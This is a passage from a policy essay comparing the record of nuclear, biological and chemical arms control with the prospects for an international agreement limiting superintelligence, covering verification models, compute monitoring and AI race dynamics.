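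Very little has followed. The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks soon. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported in late September that the talks had still not begun. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not say when it would start. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that they did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals.

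Statements like these have occasionally preceded agreements. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recalls that Reagan and Gorbachev issued the same sentence in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, but American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva by then. The five nuclear powers in the NPT repeated the sentence in January 2022, and it led to nothing. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later.

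No treaty in force capped the long-range missiles and bombers of the two largest nuclear powers between October 1977, when SALT I's limits on missiles expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. The US Senate never ratified SALT I's successor, SALT II, although both countries mostly kept to the SALT limits for the first nine of those seventeen years. Newspapers were therefore not quite right to describe the end of New START as the first time in more than fifty years that the two largest arsenals had no binding limits. Caps have lapsed before, and the two sides later agreed on new ones. This time, inspections have also ended and a third arsenal is growing.

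### Germs and gas

Biological weapons give much less reason for optimism about arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapon. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because germs seemed of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

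The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the convention, signed it and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug producer, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. President Yeltsin did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992, by which time the violations had gone on for almost as long as the treaty had existed.

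Diplomats in Geneva then spent six years drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, saying inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The first complaint was probably fair. A dangerous organism can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines, so finding nothing in an inspection would have been weak evidence that a country was complying.

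The talks have moved slowly since. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to look at verification again and asked it to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. But the convention entered 2026 with a permanent staff of about four people, no inspectors, and no binding way to check compliance. Its next full review is due by 2027.

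The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, provides for inspections even though chemical plants are hard to tell apart from weapons plants. Factories use some of the same ingredients to make pesticides and plastics. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and a permanent organisation in The Hague inspects them. The convention's 193 parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

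States cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention too. Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and went on using sarin and chlorine against its own people. In 2018 Russian operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, though Russia had supposedly destroyed its arsenal the year before. In Syria's case, however, inspectors collected the evidence and said who was responsible.

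Part of the difference between gas and germs is physical. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which are hard to hide, but a few vials of germs may be enough to start an epidemic. Generals also did not much want gas, because protected troops can fight through it. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty, so the United States gave up little by signing. The theory of agreements helps explain why states find some weapons easier to give up than others, which matters a great deal for AI.

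### Which failure the necessity claim needs

The table sets the three kinds of weapon against the four achievements.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping spread** | Nine owners, against Kennedy's 15 or 20 by 1975 | Nobody can be sure without inspections | A handful of suspected owners |
| **Caps** | On and off from 1972, none since February 2026 | None, as the treaty bans all weapons | None, as the treaty bans all weapons |
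| **Cuts** | From about 70,000 warheads to 12,187 | Open programmes closed, the secret Soviet one grew | All declared stocks destroyed |
| **Abolition** | Never close | On paper only | Nearly, apart from hidden stocks and some use |

Governments have cut the number of nuclear warheads by more than four fifths through negotiation and ordinary politics, so the claim that nothing safer than AI will reduce the nuclear danger is false if taken literally. A sensible defender would say that nothing safer will reduce the danger enough, and that past reductions don't guarantee future ones.

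Preventing a nuclear war from which survivors could not rebuild surely requires less than abolition. Whether they could rebuild depends on how many weapons explode and how much smoke blocks the sun. Nobody knows the threshold, but a world in which each power kept a couple of hundred warheads, as Britain does today with 225, would be far less likely to cross it than the world of 1986. The defender must therefore show that deep cuts are impossible, which is much harder than showing that abolition is, especially since the great powers have already made one round of deep cuts.

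The position is nearly reversed for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans them on paper, but the Soviet programme showed how little a ban can mean. Even if every state complied, the threat from small groups would remain. The pessimist therefore has a strong case on the danger that matters most to the claim, though much of that case concerns amateurs and terrorists rather than states failing to agree.

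An AI safety agreement would not fit neatly into any of the four rows. An agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe would be like preventing the spread of a weapon, which is where states have done best, except that no one yet has this one. But the NPT let the five nuclear powers keep their bombs and mainly restrained countries that had none. An AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders, the United States and China, and in this respect it would be more like the caps that Washington and Moscow have just let lapse. If the agreement only limited the size or manner of training runs, the test ban would be a closer model, because it stopped a dangerous practice without stopping the weapons programmes behind it.

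The agreements also differ in how much cheating they can survive. Fifty hidden warheads would have made little difference to a balance of 1,550 on each side. North Korea's arsenal, which the Stockholm institute puts at about 60, is a serious danger, but the NPT still largely limits the spread of nuclear weapons. If a single unsafe superintelligence could cause the loss of control, one violation would be enough to ruin an AI agreement. Even matching the NPT's record of four new nuclear states in more than fifty years would then be a disaster.

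### Luck, deterrence and the end of the Cold War

Some people think that the treaties deserve little credit for any of this. They argue that fear prevented nuclear war, because each superpower knew that the other could destroy it in reply. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that nuclear weapons had the "grim advantage" of making superpowers more careful, but thinks that treaties also helped. West Germany and Japan did not need to build bombs because America protected them, and American pressure persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. On this view, the treaties recorded what governments were going to do anyway.

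The timing of the cuts supports those who doubt that treaties caused them. The United States had more than 23,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and about 11,000 by 1994, before START I had come into force. In the autumn of 1991, the first President Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, and neither side needed so many weapons or wanted to pay for them.

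Luck probably played a part as well. In October 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov is said to have opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which makes a very high annual risk unlikely but is only weak evidence against a moderate one. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 8 per cent.

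I would not dismiss the treaties on these grounds.

The main contribution of arms control agreements was information. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases more than 300 times before the pandemic, and in 1992 international inspectors noticed that North Korea's declared plutonium did not match their samples. Kristensen and Korda say that the end of New START has removed a public source of figures on both arsenals. Governments that know less about a rival tend to plan for the worst, so the next few years will test whether the limits mattered. Bush and Gorbachev's matching announcements were also a form of agreement, even without a treaty.

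The sceptical account also does little to help the case for risky AI. If deterrence kept the peace, it has limited the nuclear danger without relying on treaties or AI, and defenders of risky AI must explain why it will stop working. If luck kept the peace, the world is in more danger than it seems, and the defenders' fear of weapons is justified. But the people who will build and regulate advanced AI would then be relying on luck too, and the threat of retaliation cannot prevent an accident in one's own laboratory.

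### How much pessimism is justified

The nuclear powers will probably not give up their last warheads in the next few decades. None of them has come close, and none has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. In more than fifty years, no one has found a reliable way to verify a ban on biological weapons, and no one is likely to find one soon. A treaty that caps the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals together also looks unlikely while China is still expanding its arsenal and no talks are under way.

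None of this supports the broader belief that rivals cannot agree to limit their own power. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow in May 1972, a few weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The INF Treaty followed one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. SIPRI (2026) describes the framework for limiting strategic nuclear arms as collapsed but the non-proliferation regime only as "under stress", which seems about right.

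In the earlier example, the pessimist put the chance of lasting limits on weapons at an invented 0.1. That is a fair guess, perhaps even a generous one, if the limits must amount to abolition. It is too low if caps and further cuts are enough, since the great powers have agreed on those before and resumed them after a long gap. So K, the cause that the pessimist blames for failure, should be narrower than distrust, which was plentiful in 1972. Two narrower causes fit the history better: states will not surrender a weapon that they think their survival depends on, and they will not rely on a ban that they cannot check. Either could apply to superintelligence, so a defender who expects an AI agreement to succeed has to show that neither does.

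## Which agreements succeed, and is an AI agreement like them?

Governments seldom open their factories and bases to foreign inspectors, even though doing so could, in principle, prove that they were keeping a ban and give other states a reason to rely on it. Their reasons for refusing help to explain which weapons they manage to limit. Those reasons can also help us test whether an AI agreement would fail for the same cause as many weapons agreements.

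### Why inspections can be dangerous

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. Much of that spending cancels out, because rivals who arm together often end up about as strong relative to each other as before. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why such rivals do not agree to stop and save the money. They think the usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, explains too little, because a state that means to comply can remove the fear by letting its rival inspect its forces.

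Monitoring can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but not so much that it helps an enemy, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

They work it out in a model of two rival states, A and B. Only B can build a new weapon, although Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both can. Each round goes as follows:

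1. A either acts against B, for example by attacking it or building up its own forces, or offers terms on whatever they are quarrelling about.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it may secretly pay for an attempt to build the weapon, which may or may not succeed in that round.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out, because B wants to bargain with its new weapon. If it fails, A may still notice it.

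Without an agreement B tries to arm, since a stronger B gets better terms. Under an agreement, A offers B better terms straight away and withdraws them if it learns of an attempt. Leaving out the discounting of future rounds, B keeps its word when

(λ + (1 − λ)*t*) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within a round, and *t* is the chance that A notices a failed attempt. *S* is the total gain from an agreement, which A can pass on to B as a reward. *G* is what the weapon would add to B's position, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose if it cheats, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat.

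Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.2. B's temptation is then 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5, and its expected loss is 2 + 8*t*, so A needs at least a 37.5 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If B can build faster, so that λ is 0.3, A needs a chance of about 71 per cent. Suppose also that any inspections good enough to raise *t* above 60 per cent would show A how to beat B with little loss to itself. An agreement is then possible in the slow case, for any *t* from 37.5 to 60 per cent, but not in the fast case, even though both states would be better off with one.

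If inspections revealed nothing else useful to a rival, some level of monitoring would always work, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state loses nothing by signing, because it would learn of a breach at once and could respond exactly as it would have without an agreement. Distrust can therefore explain why rivals fail to agree only if they also have something to hide other than the weapon itself.

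### One treaty that failed and then succeeded

Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not the share of failures to agree that the trade-off caused. They also chose the cases themselves, so it's unclear how often the trade-off matters elsewhere.

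The talks that led to the INF Treaty are the clearest case, because negotiators failed and then succeeded in reaching an agreement on the same missiles. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not keep track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could then have visited American plants that worked on stealth technology and radar.

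In the second round, from 1985, the Americans suggested close inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. Some cheating was still possible, but both sides judged the risk acceptable and signed.

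The sensor alone does not explain the agreement. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations with Washington and so had his own reasons to overrule the generals. It is hard to tell how much the trade-off eased and how much the Soviet leadership cared less about it.

Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Full access would have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons, but it might also have led to his death. Most American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

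### Would hostile states sign anyway?

The US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) explains more simply why arms control disappoints. It doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals, and calls inventing agreements to do so a popular sport among American academics. It also complains that Washington rarely acts on violations because it is so anxious to protect the arms control process.

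Coe and Vaynman answer the point about hostility well. In their model, an agreement can hold even though B would like to arm and A would like to exploit B's weakness. Their answer to the complaint about enforcement is weaker, because they assume A always withdraws B's reward as soon as it detects cheating, while real governments sometimes prefer to ignore cheating.

The naval treaties of Washington and London, signed in 1922 and 1930, support both sides. They limited battleships without inspectors, since a battleship takes years to build and spies can see it in the dock. The great powers could not agree to limit armies and aircraft, which they could hide among civilian conscripts and civilian planes. The naval limits held back spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them. Good monitoring made the treaties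 possible but could not keep unwilling governments in them. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that proving compliance without helping spies is difficult, but instead examines why adversaries do or do not negotiate.

K, the cause of failure that the pessimist about weapons must name, therefore combines states' unwillingness to limit their weapons with the difficulty of checking compliance safely. Whether states would be as unwilling to limit AI as warheads depends on what they expect to gain from AI and how much they fear losing control of it. How hard an AI agreement would be to check is a more technical question.

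### Sorting weapons by how they mix with civilian life

Almost every technology that armies use has civilian uses too. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of such technologies affect whether states can agree on limits. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on whether the two versions look different, come from different production lines and are deployed differently, and on how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and closer inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

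Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these two features. Some technologies changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and a dozen others. Many agreements, but with no inspections or restricted ones. |
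| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biotechnology before 1953, early firearms, rockets before 1970, hypersonic vehicles. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Nuclear agreements can succeed even though civilian and military programs look alike, because nuclear technology has few other uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from civilian nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because the Soviet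 Union would have less reason to attack West Germany if it could see that the country was not building a bomb.

The purpose of a spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to identify over time. Early satellites did a few simple jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what each was for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Satellites had also become essential to both armies and businesses. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. In 1978 the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify that the Shuttle was harmless.

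Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose lack of inspectors fits their theory. But five technologies is a small sample, and states may have had other reasons to keep their drones and cyber weapons. Classifying a technology also takes judgement. Vaynman has explained the success of the SALT I agreement on missiles in two ways. With Coe, she credits better satellites, whereas with Volpe, she says that missiles had become easier to tell from civilian rockets and that better satellites had little to do with it. Both changes probably helped, but neither theory can be expected to make precise predictions.

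Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in the dead zone. They argue that military AI will look like civilian AI, except perhaps in code that no state wants to show, and that AI will be part of nearly everything. But AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied, because they left out anything that merely improves other weapons. Their conclusion about AI therefore extends the theory beyond the cases that support it.

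It also concerns a different kind of agreement. To enforce a limit on military AI, an inspector must be able to tell whether a program steers a missile or a delivery van. A safety agreement would separate systems that are too dangerous for anyone to build from all the others. If it bans superintelligence for everyone, inspectors don't have to tell military versions from civilian ones.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate how others use dead-zone technologies without regulating possession. States would then respond only after the harm had happened. That may be tolerable for cyber attacks, but it would be of little use against loss of control.

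### Where a superintelligence project belongs

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use the same two variables. They agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about controlling projects to build superintelligence. They say such a project would look different from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centres, filled with specialised chips. It would also have no place in the economy until it succeeded. States could keep the computers that train it away from those that run military AI, so inspectors would learn few secrets. And because a race would be so dangerous, states should be willing to reveal those few.

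This describes a secret government project with its own site, like the one that built the first atomic bomb, better than it describes today's AI industry. The companies most likely to build superintelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are working towards it by improving the general-purpose models they already sell. The chips that train a new model can also run existing models for customers, and an operator can switch between the two without moving anything. Large cloud companies rent space in the same buildings to banks, hospitals and government departments. Many of the engineers who make a commercial model more useful would also work on its more dangerous successor.

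Superintelligence would not be part of the economy until somebody built it, but inspectors would have to monitor the means of building it, which are already widespread. This is the main difference from enrichment plants, which also have civilian customers but only enrich uranium.

In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which rivalled the best American models on many tests, on only 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. A cluster of that size draws a few megawatts, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds.

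At present, the largest training runs are fairly easy to distinguish by their size alone, and they are deeply integrated into the economy. This puts them in the same part of Vaynman and Volpe's table as warships and aircraft. States have reached agreements on such technologies by relying on their own intelligence and restricting what inspectors may see. If small clusters become enough to build something dangerous, AI will move into the dead zone.

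### What inspectors could see, and what they would miss

Chips are the easiest part to watch. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left the factory, but they would still have to find the millions that companies have already bought, including some that smugglers have moved across borders.

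Heavy electricity use is also detectable, because a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this monitoring needs no permission, like counting missile silos from space, and it reveals almost nothing that a rival doesn't already know. It shows that a data centre exists, but not what its owner is doing with it.

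To learn whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers, an inspector needs something inside the building. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly during training, but answering customers requires much less traffic between them. A device that measured the traffic without reading it might tell the two apart, much as the sensor at the missile factory recognised a banned missile. Engineers have proposed several such devices, but no two rival governments have yet relied on one. *The Manhattan Trap* also suggests whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips, on the theory that a cheat who gets past one check will fail another.

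The most detailed recent plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. The chip threshold is low because 16 H100s, working at half their top speed, would need about four years to reach the training limit. However, a university department could own that many. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the ban would have covered it.

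The suspension Bostrom hopes for, with the biggest data centres idle, would be simpler to check. An idle centre uses little power, and inspectors can confirm that it is idle without learning any secrets. But these centres also serve paying customers. If they keep doing so during the suspension, inspectors would again have to tell one use of a chip from another.

Better training methods are much harder to detect than buildings, and a small team developing them is much more like the hidden germ laboratory than the missile silo. If these methods cut the calculations needed for the same training to a third each year, then after five years a run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary users. The 2025 plan therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence,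 which means policing what scientists write and discuss.

Two other gaps are nearly as serious. Further training can make an existing model far more capable with much less computing than it took to create the model. Companies can also run an unreleased model privately, perhaps to speed up their own research, and from outside the building this looks much like serving customers.

All these methods are better suited to stopping development than to making it safe. Inspectors can check a pause by measuring how much computing is going on, but to check that a powerful system is safe they have to test it, study how its developers trained it and perhaps read its code, and companies and armies guard those secrets most closely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* lists the risks of joint safety research between rivals, including advancing each other's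 capabilities, exposing sensitive information and creating opportunities for harm. Safety inspections would carry much the same risks. This matters for the necessity claim because anyone who wants AI to remove the nuclear danger needs someone to build it eventually. A verifiable pause would give researchers time, but states would still need an agreement on how to build it.

### Paying a rival with technology

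Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, a larger gain from an agreement reduces the monitoring it needs, because a state has more to lose by cheating. In the earlier example with a fast-building B, A needed about a 71 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If the gain from the agreement rose from 10 to 20, A would need only about a 14 per cent chance.

Technology is an unusual reward in this respect, because a state that shares a discovery still has it. Stafford and Trager model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. A competitor that lags behind in a dangerous technology agrees not to pursue it, and in exchange the leader shares other technical discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries without the bomb keep their side of a similar exchange under the NPT.

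The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard would have to worry that the leader might stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to catch up. Shared discoveries keep the laggard strong enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. Neither side needs perfect monitoring, or a court or world government to enforce the bargain.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a rival far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer it concessions, while one close behind would rather try to win. Nobody can measure the gap between American and Chinese AI precisely, and it changes with each new model, so a bargain that worked one year might fail the next.

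Choosing what to share is also difficult. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons overlap, but a reactor does not help much with the final design of a bomb. Advances in AI tend to be general, so technology shared for medicine or industry might help the lagging state build what it promised not to build. The United States has also been moving away from sharing, and has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

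There is a mixed precedent for sharing safety methods. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, studies why the United States helped other nuclear powers prevent accidents in some cases but not in others. The United States shared basic safety and security technologies with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, but withheld more complex ones. Complex methods depend on know-how that scientists pass on by working together, and Ding thinks they need a good deal of trust to do this without giving away secrets. Rivals could probably share AI safety methods if a few simple techniques were enough, but if making AI safe takes years of joint work on each other's best models, they would face the secrecy problem again.

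### AI beside nuclear and biological weapons

The last column of the table shows whether each feature makes an agreement on AI easier or harder than agreements on the two kinds of weapon.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | Nine owners | Any state, and perhaps small groups in future | Two leading countries and a few companies | Easier, for now |
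| **Visible inputs** | Uranium, plutonium and large plants | Almost none | Chips and power, but not methods | Easier than biology, harder than nuclear |
| **Civilian value** | Mostly electricity | Medicine and farming | Most of the economy | Harder |
| **Speed of change** | Slow | Fast | Very fast | Harder |
| **Gain from cheating** | Large for a first bomb, small for one more | Limited for a state that has better weapons | Possibly decisive | Harder |
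| **How long it must hold** | As long as anyone could build them | As long as anyone could build them | Until someone can build AI safely | Easier, if that time comes |

The small number of actors is an advantage, because two governments can bargain more easily than nine, and both have some power over their own companies. This advantage may not last if training gets cheaper.

The speed of AI development matters because diplomacy is slow. The talks on intermediate-range missiles took seven years, and the missiles changed little in that time. Seven years ago the leading language model was GPT-2, which could seldom write a coherent page. An AI treaty that took as long to negotiate could regulate methods that nobody used any more.

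Of the factors compared, the gain from cheating is the least favorable to an AI agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, and a ban on superintelligence is a limit of zero. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model rivals racing to use a dangerous new military technology and similarly find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins. If the builder could not control a superintelligence, though, cheating might bring no gain, which is why Katzke and Futerman see the contest as a trust dilemma.

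The distinction in the last row, between state risks and step risks, could help an AI agreement most. McAleese took it from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Nuclear war is a state risk because it threatens people for as long as the weapons exist, whereas a step risk, such as the arrival of superintelligence, does not grow simply because the transition takes longer. Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running is no safer than walking.

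Limits on weapons must therefore hold more or less permanently. A pause on superintelligence would need to hold only until somebody knew how to build it safely. Suppose either kind of agreement has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only a 22 per cent chance of lasting fifty. So states that are not very good at keeping agreements might still keep a short one.

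Two things weaken this advantage. First, nobody knows whether ten years of research would be enough. If it were not, the pause would have to continue while chips and methods improved, and the danger of someone building an unsafe system would become a state risk too. Second, a successful first system would end the danger only if its owners, or the system itself, could stop others from building unsafe ones.

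This advantage can still be measured using the earlier example, where the pessimist gave lasting limits on weapons a chance of 0.1 and needed an AI agreement to have a chance of about 0.64. If lasting means fifty years, and signed limits have a 22 per cent chance of surviving that long, the pessimist must think states have about a 46 per cent chance of signing them. If an AI agreement were equally likely to be signed but had to hold for only ten years, its overall chance would be about 0.34. That is more than three times the chance for weapons limits, but only about half of the 0.64 needed. To reach 0.64, the chance of states signing an AI agreement would have to be about 86 per cent, even though they would gain more by cheating and inspectors would have trouble detecting it.

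## Does safe AI need an international agreement at all?

A defender of risky AI can agree that an AI treaty would fail as arms control treaties have, and reply that safe AI does not require one. If one country or company could make AI safe for everybody, the second premise of the consistency objection would be false, and we could infer little about AI from the failures of arms control. This is the strongest reply to the objection because the defender does not have to show that AI is easier to regulate than warheads.

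### Asteroids and smallpox

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low, round island where each person owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall at the end of it. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so one lazy neighbour can flood everyone. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the least careful party. Hirshleifer contrasted it with cases where only the best effort counts. Scott Barrett used the same contrast to sort global dangers in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*

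Deflecting an asteroid is a single-best-effort problem, because one capable party can solve it for everyone. In 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. If a dangerous one were heading for Earth, the United States could try the same without a treaty, and if it worked, countries that had contributed nothing would be protected too. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. While the virus survived in any country, travellers could carry it back to the others, so every country remained at risk until the last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977.

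States can sometimes solve weakest-link problems. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the smallpox campaign during the Cold War, and richer countries sent vaccine and staff to places that could not eliminate the disease alone. But no country gained by letting smallpox persist at home, whereas a developer that skips safety work may gain a lead.

### The reply

Disarmament needs several parties. If the United States destroyed all its warheads, Russia's would be as dangerous as before. Alignment looks more like deflecting an asteroid, because in principle only one team has to solve the problem.

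That team could then protect everyone in two ways. It could publish its method, which other developers would have reason to adopt because hardly anyone wants an AI that disobeys its owner. Or it could use its lead to stop others from building unsafe systems. Neither requires rivals to trust each other or let inspectors into their data centres, so the usual causes of failed treaties would not matter.

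However, the careful team has to be in front, and it has to stay careful while others try to overtake it.

### Why a leader might cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the original model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

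A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill varies a lot between teams, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice alone, all *n* teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* changes two things:

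- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*.

The two balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = ½, half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. This is a coordination failure, because both would get 0.5 on average if they agreed on full safety, but either could then improve its odds by cheating.

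Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose lower safety levels. If teams also know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind the leader, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. It stops competing when these payoffs are equal, so the leader wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows only a 30 per cent chance that the AI is safe. Halving enmity raises this to 60 per cent.

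The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 3** | 0% | 15% | 30% |

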